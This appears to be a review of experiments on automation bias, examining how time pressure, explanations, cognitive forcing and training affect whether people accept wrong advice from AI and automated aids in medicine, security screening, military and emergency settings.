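To measure automation bias, researchers can record a person's answer without the aid and again with it. The clearest sign of bias is when the person gives up a right answer for the aid's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found such reversals at rates of 6% to 11% across several medical specialties. The studies of these reversals that it lists from the review were published between 1999 and 2006, long before current AI. It also cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so if clinicians working alone got 20 cases in 100 wrong, wrong advice would raise the number to about 25.

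Dratsch and colleagues found a much larger effect in a mammography experiment published in 2023. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated system that they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms graded correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

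Part of the gap between these results may come from how overturned judgments are counted. If the aid is usually right, they are rare as a share of all cases but can be common among cases where it is wrong. Spread over all 40 mammograms, the fall in Dratsch's experiment comes to about 11% for the very experienced radiologists and 18% for the inexperienced ones. The rate per wrong suggestion is a better measure of the overseer, because the rate per case also depends on how often the aid errs.

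Automation bias persists with newer systems. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomised trial in which doctors using a large language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses.

None of these figures shows the effect of a deadline, which may make advice harder to check but can also make good advice more valuable. In *The PERFORM Study*, trainee doctors in obstetrics and gynaecology, working without advice, answered 73% of questions correctly without a time limit and 50% with one, while language models' accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. A trainee who knew those averages would be right to rely on the model more when hurried, so greater reliance under time pressure is not in itself a bias. To detect a bias, experiments need to test whether people also accept more of the wrong advice.

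### Pathologists with ten seconds

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 pathologists, trainees and other pathology staff. Participants estimated what share of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because some genetic tests can mislead if the sample contains too few tumour cells. Each participant judged 20 images without AI and then, at least two weeks later, the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. For half the images in each round, a timer counted down from 10 seconds.

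The AI's advice reduced the pathology staff's average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the timer, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. The staff also moved further towards the AI's estimates when hurried. On the study's measure of reliance, someone who first said 20%, saw an AI estimate of 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5, while someone who adopted the AI's figure would score 1. The average score rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it, a statistically significant difference. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), which analyses the same estimates, found that the staff's confidence barely changed, at 3.65 and 3.63 on a five-point scale.

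Rosbach and colleagues measured automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. They counted a case when a person's estimate was on the correct side of the threshold but moved to the wrong side after the person saw an AI estimate on the wrong side. They found 38 cases among the 560 aided estimates, or about 7%, with 19 in hurried trials and 19 in unhurried ones. The errors were larger in hurried trials, averaging 27.8 percentage points compared with 19.4. The researchers conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but no more frequent.

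The first half of that conclusion is weakly supported. The errors varied so widely that a gap of this size could easily arise by chance between two groups of 19, and the researchers did not test it statistically. Also, nobody judged the images twice without the AI. An estimate near 25% can cross the threshold on a second look, so ordinary inconsistency may account for some of the 38 cases, and for some of the 29 in which a wrong estimate moved to the right side after the AI's advice. The rise in overall reliance is better established than the change in severity.

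In their 2026 reanalysis, Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the person's own first estimate did, and that the AI's influence grew under the time limit. More experienced staff relied on the AI less.

### Faces and luggage

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) asked 129 US adults whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. After the photographs disappeared, participants answered, saw a simulated facial recognition system's answer, and answered again with no time limit. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

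Participants were right in 65% of trials on their own and 79% with the system's help. Anyone who had copied all of the system's verdicts would have done much better than the average participant. Having less time made participants change their answers more often, in 17.7% of trials after a 2-second look and 14.8% after a 10-second look. This was partly because their first answers were worse after the shorter look, so they disagreed with the system more often.

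The experiment was less informative about wrong advice, because the system made only two errors at each viewing time. When the system was wrong, participants' accuracy fell by 44% of its starting value after a 2-second look and by 31% after a 10-second look. The difference between the two viewing times was not statistically significant, but with so few errors the experiment could have missed a real effect.

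The participants were poor overseers at every speed. Based on the counts that Hua and colleagues report, they reversed roughly 27% of the AI's errors (*r*) and 17% of its right answers (*f*). With a system this accurate, *r* has to be 12 times *f* before a veto helps, and here it was about 1.6 times *f*. When participants' first answers conflicted with the system's, they gave way about half the time if it was right and about 40% of the time if it was wrong, so they could barely tell the difference. They no longer had the photographs to check, and the researchers had placed the system's errors on pairs that real recognition software had found to be close calls.

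Operators may have more time at work than participants have in these experiments. Hua and colleagues mention passport controls with target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger, and *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages*, a study of an Italian recognition system, notes that trained operators usually have no strict time limit and can look again.

An experiment on luggage screening gave a different result. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images, which they uncovered a piece at a time with a mouse. Some had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated beforehand whether the bag was dangerous.

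The shorter limit cut accuracy from 90% to 84%, mainly because people missed more weapons. But the researchers found no sign that hurried people depended more on the aid. Participants did slightly worse with the aid than without it (86% compared with 88%), so depending on it more would not have helped them. The researchers also say that 5 seconds may have been too long. Earlier experiments by Rice and colleagues used much shorter limits and did find that haste increased dependence.

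*Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports two other luggage experiments, which varied when the advice arrived. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each bag. Time pressure lowered performance both with and without an aid when the advice came before the inspection, but harmed only people working without an aid when it came afterwards. Time pressure never improved overall performance, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

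Other researchers have cited that paper for opposite conclusions. Rosbach and colleagues cite it as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short, while Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, emphasise that participants agreed with many wrong recommendations. The cited paper's main results are about performance, which can fall whether people follow an aid too much or too little, so they do not establish that time pressure reduces reliance.

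### Puzzles against the clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) used a game in which players chose a medicine for a sick alien by applying rules to its symptoms. An AI suggested a medicine and gave a short reason. It picked the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20%, and a wrong one 20%. Players under time pressure saw one clock for the whole session and another that allowed 60 seconds per alien, though they could take longer.

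In the main experiment, 316 people played for 20 minutes, with or without the clocks. Some saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and others had to give their own answer first. Among players who saw it immediately, the clocks raised the share of wrong or inferior suggestions they followed from 41% to 59%. Among those who answered first, the share rose from 36% to 44%, which Swaroop and colleagues describe as a marginal increase.

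The AI improved accuracy more for hurried players, even though they accepted more of its bad advice than unhurried players did. Time limits cut accuracy from 66% to 51% among players without the AI, but only from 77% to 74% among those who received its suggestions immediately.

Under time pressure, answering before seeing the AI's advice took about 14 seconds longer per puzzle and did not significantly improve average accuracy. It did seem to help the players most inclined to follow bad advice. In an exploratory analysis, it raised their accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%, but only slowed them down on easy ones. A call-taker might be able to spare 14 seconds for a doubtful case, but a pilot responding to a TCAS II resolution advisory could not.

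An earlier experiment with 159 players alternated five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. Players who had played with a clock kept hurrying after the researchers removed it. If hospital or control-room staff do the same, a busy hour could affect how carefully they check advice in the quiet hour that follows.

An experiment with a task closer to control-room work had similar results. In Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants assigned uncrewed vehicles to missions with the help of automated advice. Salatino and colleagues report that participants with 12 seconds to decide detected fewer of the errors in the advice than those with 25.

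Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. Their participants answered first, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final decision. The researchers separately varied the time for the first look and the time for reconsidering. People followed the AI more when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task.

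### Why haste has different effects

The order of events explains some of the conflict between these results. In psychology, anchoring is the tendency for the first piece of information a person receives to draw their later judgments toward it. Moving away from an anchor takes effort, so people in a hurry tend to stay closer to it.

When people see the AI's advice together with the problem, they anchor on the advice, and haste makes them rely on it more. This fits the results for the puzzle players who saw suggestions immediately and for the pathology staff, who could see the AI's figure during their 10 seconds. In an experiment described in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, extra time weakened people's anchoring on AI advice. In the experiment by Cao and colleagues, people anchored on their own first answer. Extra time allowed them to move towards the AI's answer, but when rushed they stayed with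 their own.

A short look also weakens the first answer, as in the face experiment, and people's confidence in that answer seems to affect whether they switch to the system's. When the system was right, participants switched to its verdict in 30% of the trials where they had called their own answer a guess, but in only 7% of those where they had felt certain. When it was wrong, the figures were almost the same, at 33% and 7%.

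Whether people can check the advice also matters. A luggage screener who finds the knife no longer needs the aid. Participants in the face experiment could no longer see the photographs, so even with more time they could only weigh their memory against the system's record. Time pressure should do the most harm when checking is possible but slow. In the alien game, for example, players could quickly confirm that a medicine was acceptable but needed longer to discover that another was better.

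Advice can also take time to use. A user can take in a red circle or the word "threat" almost instantly, but a page of text takes longer. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions alone and then with a search engine for medical literature. The search engine raised the share of correct answers by 29 percentage points under low time pressure but by only 10 under high time pressure. It was not an AI adviser, but a long AI answer would make similar demands on a hurried reader. Designers of urgent advice therefore face a dilemma, because a one-word instruction is the easiest to use in time but gives the user the least to check.

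The 2021 luggage experiment fits the anchoring explanation least well, because participants saw the advice first and time pressure still did not make them rely on it more. The most likely reason is the aid's mediocre record.

### Decisions to use force

Salatino and colleagues tested time pressure in simulated life-and-death decisions. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack. They had 15 seconds to decide in some blocks of trials and 4 in others, sometimes with an AI recommendation. They attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly was not, and 60% of the hard cases, which set a military gain against harm to civilians or infrastructure.

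The type of situation was the only factor the researchers reported as affecting these choices. They reported no effect of time pressure or the AI, and they did not say how often participants followed its recommendations. But participants felt less responsible with the AI, averaging 69 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 75 without it. They also felt less responsible with 4 seconds (71) than with 15 (73).

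Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower responsibility rating under the shorter time limit as support for the idea that time pressure leads to overreliance. It is weak support, since a person can feel less responsible for a rushed decision without having relied on the AI. The ratings are relevant to the argument that having a human overseer makes someone accountable for the outcome, because both the AI and the shorter limit slightly weakened participants' sense that the decision was theirs.

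*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants identified enemies and civilians from images shown only briefly, then decided whether to use lethal force. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

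Because the robot's opinions were random, they gave participants no good reason to change their minds. This makes the experiments a cleaner test of undue influence than ones with a useful adviser, but a poorer guide to how people treat a system with a good record, which they may have sound reasons to follow. Participants also could not check what they had seen, so the experiments show deference under uncertainty. They did not compare shorter with longer deadlines, so they do not show whether haste had an effect.

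### Staged emergencies

A few researchers have staged emergencies instead of showing participants an on-screen clock. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide each participant to a meeting room, and it guided half of them badly. Artificial smoke then filled the corridor and an alarm sounded. All 26 participants followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit, although they could have left the way they had come in. In a small follow-up, most participants did not take the known way out even when the robot pointed into a dark room with no visible exit.

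The main experiment compared people who had seen the robot guide well with people who had seen it guide badly, and found that a recent failure deterred no one from following it. Every participant had a robot, so the experiment cannot show how many would have chosen the unfamiliar exit without one. Some may have assumed that a robot standing in a university corridor during an alarm was there to guide people out, or that the smoke was not dangerous. The result is a decade old and concerns people who had met the robot only minutes before.

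First aid is a harder test because people must carry out the advice properly as well as accept it. Grace, Son and colleagues (2025) recruited 25 students and staff with no first-aid training for *Human-AI Communication in First Aid Response*. Each participant entered a cubicle and found a mannequin pumping fake blood from a deep shoulder wound. A phone rang, and a voice version of ChatGPT-3 acted as an emergency call-taker. Trained evaluators scored whether the participant found the wound, covered it with cloth or gauze, pressed firmly and kept pressing.

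Twenty of the 25 pairs failed, but the participants who failed trusted the chatbot about as much as those who succeeded (18.6 versus 18.0 on a scale from 5 to 25) and were about as confident in their own abilities. Participants had no way to tell that the treatment was going wrong, and the chatbot could not see the wound.

Bad instructions explain only part of the failure, because successful and unsuccessful participants received mostly the same advice. The chatbot told 24 of the 25 participants to apply pressure and 23 to use a cloth, but it told only 18 to maintain the pressure, and it told 13 to move the victim's body, which can do harm. In one session, the participant answered "No" when the chatbot asked whether the victim was conscious and breathing, but the chatbot went on to ask about the wound and never mentioned chest compressions. Participants rarely asked the chatbot anything and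 never told it what they needed. They answered its questions and waited for the next instruction, so neither they nor the chatbot checked the treatment as a whole.

Grace and colleagues had no control group, such as people who received no help or help from a human call-taker, so the 80% failure rate cannot show whether the chatbot made matters better or worse. Participants also faced no deadline and decided for themselves when they had finished. The strongest finding is that there was no link between trust and success. This finding does not depend on a control group, but it is still rough because there were only five successes.

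The sessions took place in early 2024, and newer systems give much better instructions. UC San Diego's *AI-Powered CPR Coach Outperforms 911 Dispatchers in Guiding Bystander Resuscitation* describes an AI tool that coaches bystanders through cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). Researchers compared it with dispatchers in recordings of real emergency calls. According to TrendWatching, the dispatchers covered 85% of the guideline checklist for basic steps and the tool covered 100%. On finer points, such as letting the chest rise fully between compressions, the dispatchers covered 63% and the tool covered 99%.

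This comparison has the human benchmark that the mannequin study lacked, but it scores only the advice, without measuring what the bystander does. Most of the people who failed to stop the mannequin's bleeding had been told to press on the wound. A test of the newer tool would need to put untrained people beside a mannequin, randomly assign them to the AI or a dispatcher, and measure their compressions.

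### Cadets and civilians

Most of these participants were novices, which leaves open whether training protects against automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 civilians from nine countries, all 25 or younger and with some university education. Everyone had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

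Cadets changed their answers after 14% of recommendations and civilians after 23%. Describing the adviser as well tested rather than still in testing nearly doubled how often the cadets changed their answers, but made almost no difference to the civilians. For the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer themselves, Kahn and colleagues counted how often participants gave up their own answer for wrong advice from the AI. They conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and had better calibrated trust.

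The cadets' attitudes fit that conclusion. They were both more enthusiastic about AI's benefits and more worried about its dangers than the civilians were. On balance they disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the civilians agreed.

Training is one possible explanation, since West Point teaches its students about AI and military decisions. But the researchers did not assign anyone to training, and the two groups differed in other ways, including their skill at the task. In untimed practice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, while the civilians identified 52%, barely better than chance. People have more reason to accept advice when they can't identify the aircraft themselves, so skill at recognising aircraft could produce much of the difference, even if lessons about AI had no effect.

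Another problem is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people direct experience of AI errors. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had not changed enough to matter, but they acknowledge that wider exposure to AI explains some of the cadets' greater knowledge. A stronger test would randomly assign cadets to learn about AI errors, practise identifying aircraft, or do neither, and then give them all the same seven-second limit.

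## Experiments on explanations and other aids to understanding

People who receive AI advice in a hurry often cannot tell right advice from wrong, and designers hope that helping them understand the system will solve this. Suppose a program listens to an emergency call and flags a cardiac arrest. Besides the alert, it could show the call-taker:

- a confidence score, such as "82% likely"
- highlighted evidence, such as the caller's words "he keeps making a snoring noise"
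- a stated reason, such as "unresponsive, with abnormal breathing"
- the system's known limits, such as a warning that it makes more errors on noisy lines.

To test Lee and See's prediction that such understanding calibrates trust, an experiment must include some wrong advice and report those cases separately.

### The Ohio State study

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten past intensive care cases and judged how likely the patient was to need emergency attention. A display always showed the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. Participants worked under four conditions: with no AI, with an AI prediction of the chance of an emergency, with AI annotations that marked the relevant data, or with both.

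Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) explains that better performance meant higher concern for the emergency patients and lower for the others. The researchers compared performance with and without AI, so "50% better" does not mean participants identified 50% more emergencies.

Neither account gives the exact formula, but a fall of more than 100% makes sense if the score measures how well the ratings separate the two groups of patients. Suppose nurses working alone give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and the others 3, a gap of four points. Widening the gap to six points would be a 50% improvement. Performance would fall by 100% if the gap vanished, and by more than 100% if nurses worried more about the non-emergency patients than the emergency ones.

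When the AI's predictions were most accurate, participants performed 53% to 67% better than they did without AI (the university says 50% to 60%). When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo says "swept everything else away". Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the data on the screen did not support the prediction.

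The AI struggled with some cases that unaided participants found easy, so the participants and the AI had looked complementary. But when the AI gave a misleading prediction on those easy cases, participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa. Further analysis suggested that they could not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong.

These figures describe the AI at its best and worst, not its average effect. As a rough illustration, if nine in ten predictions were of the best kind and one in ten of the worst, average performance would still be about 43% better than without AI. This takes the middle of each range and assumes that both use the same baseline. Morey and colleagues object to such averages because they hide the danger that the AI's errors pose to some patients. The study provides less evidence about experienced staff, since only 12 participants were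 licensed nurses. Its four conditions varied the kind of help but not the time available.

### Explanations and wrong advice

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier studies, including one by Bansal and colleagues from 2021, in which people and the AI were about equally accurate. In these studies, explanations gave no improvement over showing the prediction alone, and they increased people's reliance on both right and wrong predictions. Similar accuracy makes the test fairer, because if the AI is much more accurate than the people, anything that makes them defer to it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

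In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), AI-written explanations made people rely on the AI more, largely when it was wrong, without meaningfully changing overall accuracy. Participants were best at telling right predictions from wrong ones when they saw only the prediction. The most persuasive explanations also slowed them down.

Doctors may also accept too many AI predictions. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten specialists in Pavia, Italy, to review AI predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Each specialist saw ten cases with three kinds of explanation: a ranked list of factors, a decision tree and a network of probabilities. They had watched a training video and knew that some predictions were wrong. They agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong.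 Even if they accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

That figure probably overstates the problem. A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and the researchers suspect that many of these cases were borderline. Participants also all saw the five right predictions before the five wrong ones, which may have increased their trust. The study had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that the explanations caused the agreement.

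*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000. Everyone received AI advice, and about half also saw how much each feature of the car had contributed to it. The researchers had tampered with the AI's inputs so that it was right only half the time. On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one about once in the 12 tasks and corrected a wrong answer 0.6 times.

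Matschak and colleagues found that an AI that seems transparent may affect people in opposing ways. Participants who found the AI more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome, and both beliefs were associated with more switches from a right decision to a wrong one. Among participants with similar beliefs about competence and responsibility, those who found the AI more transparent made fewer such switches. The harmful effect was larger, so overall, participants who found the AI more transparent made more of these switches.

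However, the researchers did not randomly assign these beliefs, which participants reported in a questionnaire after the task. They did randomly assign the explanations, but the correlation between receiving one and switching from right to wrong was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance with 200 people. The experiment therefore supports a plausible account of how explanations could mislead people, but it provides only weak evidence that they did. The AI used in the experiment was also no more accurate than chance.

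### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people decide, not always consciously, whether checking an AI is worth the effort. In many earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much work as doing the task, so people had little reason to read it carefully. The researchers tested this idea in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI.

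On easy mazes, participants followed wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, which took much more effort to solve alone, participants given an explanation followed wrong advice less often. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced overreliance further. Paying people more for right answers also reduced it, which suggests that they had been able to check the advice but had not always bothered.

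Morey and colleagues deny that a lack of effort explains their own results. The difference may lie in the tasks. People can check a suggested path through a maze by tracing it, but a nurse cannot check a prediction that a patient will deteriorate tonight, however hard they try, because they have only the same incomplete data as the AI.

The cost of checking can be expressed in seconds. Let *c* be the time a person needs to check the advice with the explanation, *s* the time they need to solve the case alone, and *b* the part of the time budget left for deciding. The explanation can help when:

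*c* < *s* and *c* ≤ *b*

Suppose a call-taker has 20 seconds to decide whether a caller is describing a cardiac arrest, but would need 40 seconds of questions to work it out alone. If the program highlights "he keeps making a snoring noise", the call-taker can confirm this with one question in 10 seconds, so the explanation makes it possible to check in time. A check that took 25 seconds would be quicker than working it out alone but still too slow. If the call-taker could decide alone in 8 seconds, reading the explanation would waste time.

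The only reading times from the Pavia study come from two specialists who thought aloud as they worked, which probably slowed them. They spent an average of 17 seconds on the ranked list and more than 30 on the decision tree. The ranked list alone would take up most of the call-taker's 20 seconds. Even with this much time, the specialists showed little scepticism, as both agreed with 90% of the predictions.

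Aids that make checking faster must also let people catch errors. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Some participants had the whole article, some had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and others had an explanation written by a language model. The paragraphs and the explanation both saved time. People with the paragraphs judged the answers about as well as those with the whole article, but people with the explanation missed more errors.

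The explanations failed as a check because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Occasionally an explanation gave reasons against a wrong answer instead, but this happened too rarely to protect readers. The paragraphs came from the article itself, so a reader could find a contradiction that the AI had missed. For a call-taker, the caller's recorded words would be a better check than a fluent summary of why the program flagged a possible cardiac arrest.

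### Explanations under pressure

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested explanations with and without a deadline. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task on which unaided people do little better than chance. Participants answered, saw AI advice that was wrong half the time, and answered again. One group received no explanation, another saw highlighted words, and a third read reasons written by ChatGPT. Each participant judged some reviews for a simple bonus, some with a penalty for errors, and some with a 30-second limit for earning the bonus.

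When only the simple bonus was at stake, the written reasons helped people accept more correct advice and reject more incorrect advice. The time limit cancelled these benefits and made people who saw highlighted words worse at both. Participants used only about 20 of their 30 seconds, so they rushed even though they had time to read more carefully. The time people feel they have may therefore limit an explanation's usefulness as much as the actual deadline does.

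The penalty for errors made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, but their overall accuracy barely changed. The extra effort may have achieved little because a fake review, unlike a wrong path through a maze, contains nothing that lets a careful reader confirm it is wrong. When words were highlighted, the penalty did help people accept more correct advice without accepting more wrong advice.

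Overall accuracy was highest with the written reasons, but it is hard to attribute this to better understanding. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to justify whatever verdict the AI had given, and it could have argued equally well for the opposite one. Participants could not learn from the reasons how the AI had reached its verdict.

### Deciding first and deliberate friction

Designers can make people think before they accept advice, instead of explaining it, by asking for their own answer before showing the advice or by imposing a wait. Psychologists call this cognitive forcing. In an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Vasconcelos and colleagues describe, it made people rely less on wrong predictions but also less on right ones, so there was no clear overall gain. Participants did best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

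In the experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, deciding before seeing the AI's advice added about 14 seconds per case for people solving puzzles under time pressure. The added time is generally however long a person needs to solve the case unaided, so this approach suits a doctor reading a routine scan better than an emergency call-taker.

A less demanding version is to show the advice only when the person and the AI disagree. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this on 86 people who judged whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. People who saw its advice immediately were right in about 92.3% of cases, and those who saw it only after a disagreement were right in 93.2%. The difference was not statistically significant.

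People were less likely to follow wrong advice when they answered before seeing it than when they saw it immediately. But sometimes their first answer matched the AI's wrong one, so no disagreement prompted them to reconsider. Including these cases, people answering first gave the wrong answer in about 38% of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 28% when they saw its advice immediately.

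In another of their experiments, participants saw advice only if they asked for it, which they did in about 27% of trials, apparently when they were unsure. They then tended to follow it whether it was right or wrong, and overall performance did not change. In a further experiment, participants could request a score showing how similar the AI judged the two faces to be, which is close to a confidence score. They did worse on trials where they requested it, mainly because they rejected correct advice. They may have requested it on harder pairs or when they already doubted the AI, so the score may not have caused the worse performance, but it did not help them tell good advice from bad.

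Showing only part of an explanation is another form of cognitive forcing. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, partial explanations reduced participants' reliance on wrong suggestions when they looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Participants could check the answers themselves in both tasks, so the result may not apply to medical predictions. *AI Help Me Think but for Myself* tested an AI that responded to users' own reasoning about an investment instead of recommending one. This led to slightly better outcomes but took more mental effort than recommendations did. In an emergency, few people have time to explain their reasoning to an AI.

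*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes two aids that deliberately add friction: "reflection machines", which ask the user why the system might have reached its conclusion and what it could have missed, and "defeaters", which explicitly warn that an output may be unreliable. The researchers accept that reflection machines need at least some spare time, and suggest using them at stages of an operation where people have it. A hospital could use one when it reviews the day's triage decisions, but should not make a nurse use one while treating a patient who has stopped breathing. A defeater can be much faster if it is a single familiar signal, but it works only when the system can detect its own unreliability.

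### Showing the underlying data

The paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues worked because they let people see the source for themselves. In an emergency, the equivalent would be the heart trace, the caller's words or the radar picture. Glancing at a familiar instrument may take only a second or two, so this is one of the few checks people could make when time is short.

People can follow a machine's wrong advice even when they have data that contradicts it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1992 simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine after a fire. Three-quarters of the pilots who used it did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those who used a traditional checklist.

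Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see it but still defer to the machine. Displaying the data more prominently could reduce the weak form, but it gives people who have already seen the data no new reason to believe it. The Ohio State participants had vital signs and laboratory results on screen throughout, and the ratings alone cannot show whether they overlooked or discounted them.

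Showing people only selected data can also hide what the system missed. Irons and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who worked from extracted passages were faster than those who searched the full text, but more likely to miss key information. In their own experiment, people also seemed to do better with the whole article when the answer was complex. Highlighting may help a call-taker reject a false alarm and so avoid a commission error, but it is unlikely to reveal a cardiac arrest that the program never flagged.

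### Training and testing before the emergency

People who learn a system's limits in advance need only a moment to recall them when making a decision. The University of York recommends teaching clinicians about the limitations of AI to counter overreliance. Such teaching works best when the limits are simple and stable, as those of TCAS II are.

Telling people about a system's limits has not always been enough. The Volvo researchers told drivers about the car's limits, but more than a quarter still hit the obstacle. Although the Pavia specialists knew that some predictions were wrong, their video taught them how to read the explanations but not which patients the AI tended to misjudge. Neither group practised on a range of the system's real errors. Such practice might work better because it would teach people to recognise failures, rather than just that failures happen. A fair trial would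 compare it with ordinary instruction and test both groups on new errors at the speed of the real job.

Morey and colleagues recommend testing people and AI together, rather than the algorithm alone, before anyone relies on the system. They call this joint activity testing. Developers should use a range of difficult cases in which the AI does well, poorly and in between, and report the results for each kind separately. Morey and colleagues also warn that fixing each fault found is not enough, because no test covers every situation and a fix can introduce new faults. Staff must also be able to recover from failures that nobody predicted.

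Testers have to choose the cases deliberately. If an AI is right 95% of the time, 100 random cases will contain only about five errors, too few to show how often people catch them. A test with 50 right and 50 wrong predictions can measure how often people correct errors (*r*) and how often they change right answers to wrong ones (*f*). Testers can then use the AI's real error rate to calculate whether the person improves on the AI alone. But people who see errors in half the cases may become more suspicious than they would be at work, so the test may overstate their performance unless the errors are spread thinly among many routine cases.

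Joint testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and it requires expertise. Most of the Ohio State laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants. Morey and colleagues say that every test they have run found significant vulnerabilities, and that organisations used the results to accept, reject or further develop a product. But they are promoting their own method, and they do not compare harm in organisations that did and did not use it.

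## Trials and field studies in hospitals and emergency dispatch

To find out whether AI alerts prevent harm, researchers have to compare patients whose carers received the alerts with patients whose carers did not. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, looked for studies that made this comparison in the everyday care of adults in clinics, emergency departments and general medical wards. They found only nine, six of them randomised. In most of the nine, the alerts improved the process of care, for example by getting antibiotics to patients sooner. Four reported fewer deaths, but only one was a randomised trial. Random assignment matters because staff who have time to answer an alert may also give better care in other ways.

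### Sepsis alerts in emergency departments

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. Its early signs are vague, but the first treatment is standard and includes antibiotics. In *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues (2026) cite research linking each hour's delay in giving antibiotics to a 4% to 7% higher risk of death in adults. Since the added risk is measured by the hour, staff have time to examine the patient before they act.

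Taj and colleagues describe a trial of 574 patients with sepsis in a Thai emergency department, published by Kijpaisalratana and colleagues in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned work shifts to either machine learning alerts on a shared screen or a conventional alert based on fixed rules. With the AI alert, 68.4% of patients received antibiotics within an hour, compared with 60.1% with the conventional one. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about half a percentage point to 16 points, according to a rough calculation that ignores the grouping of patients into shifts.

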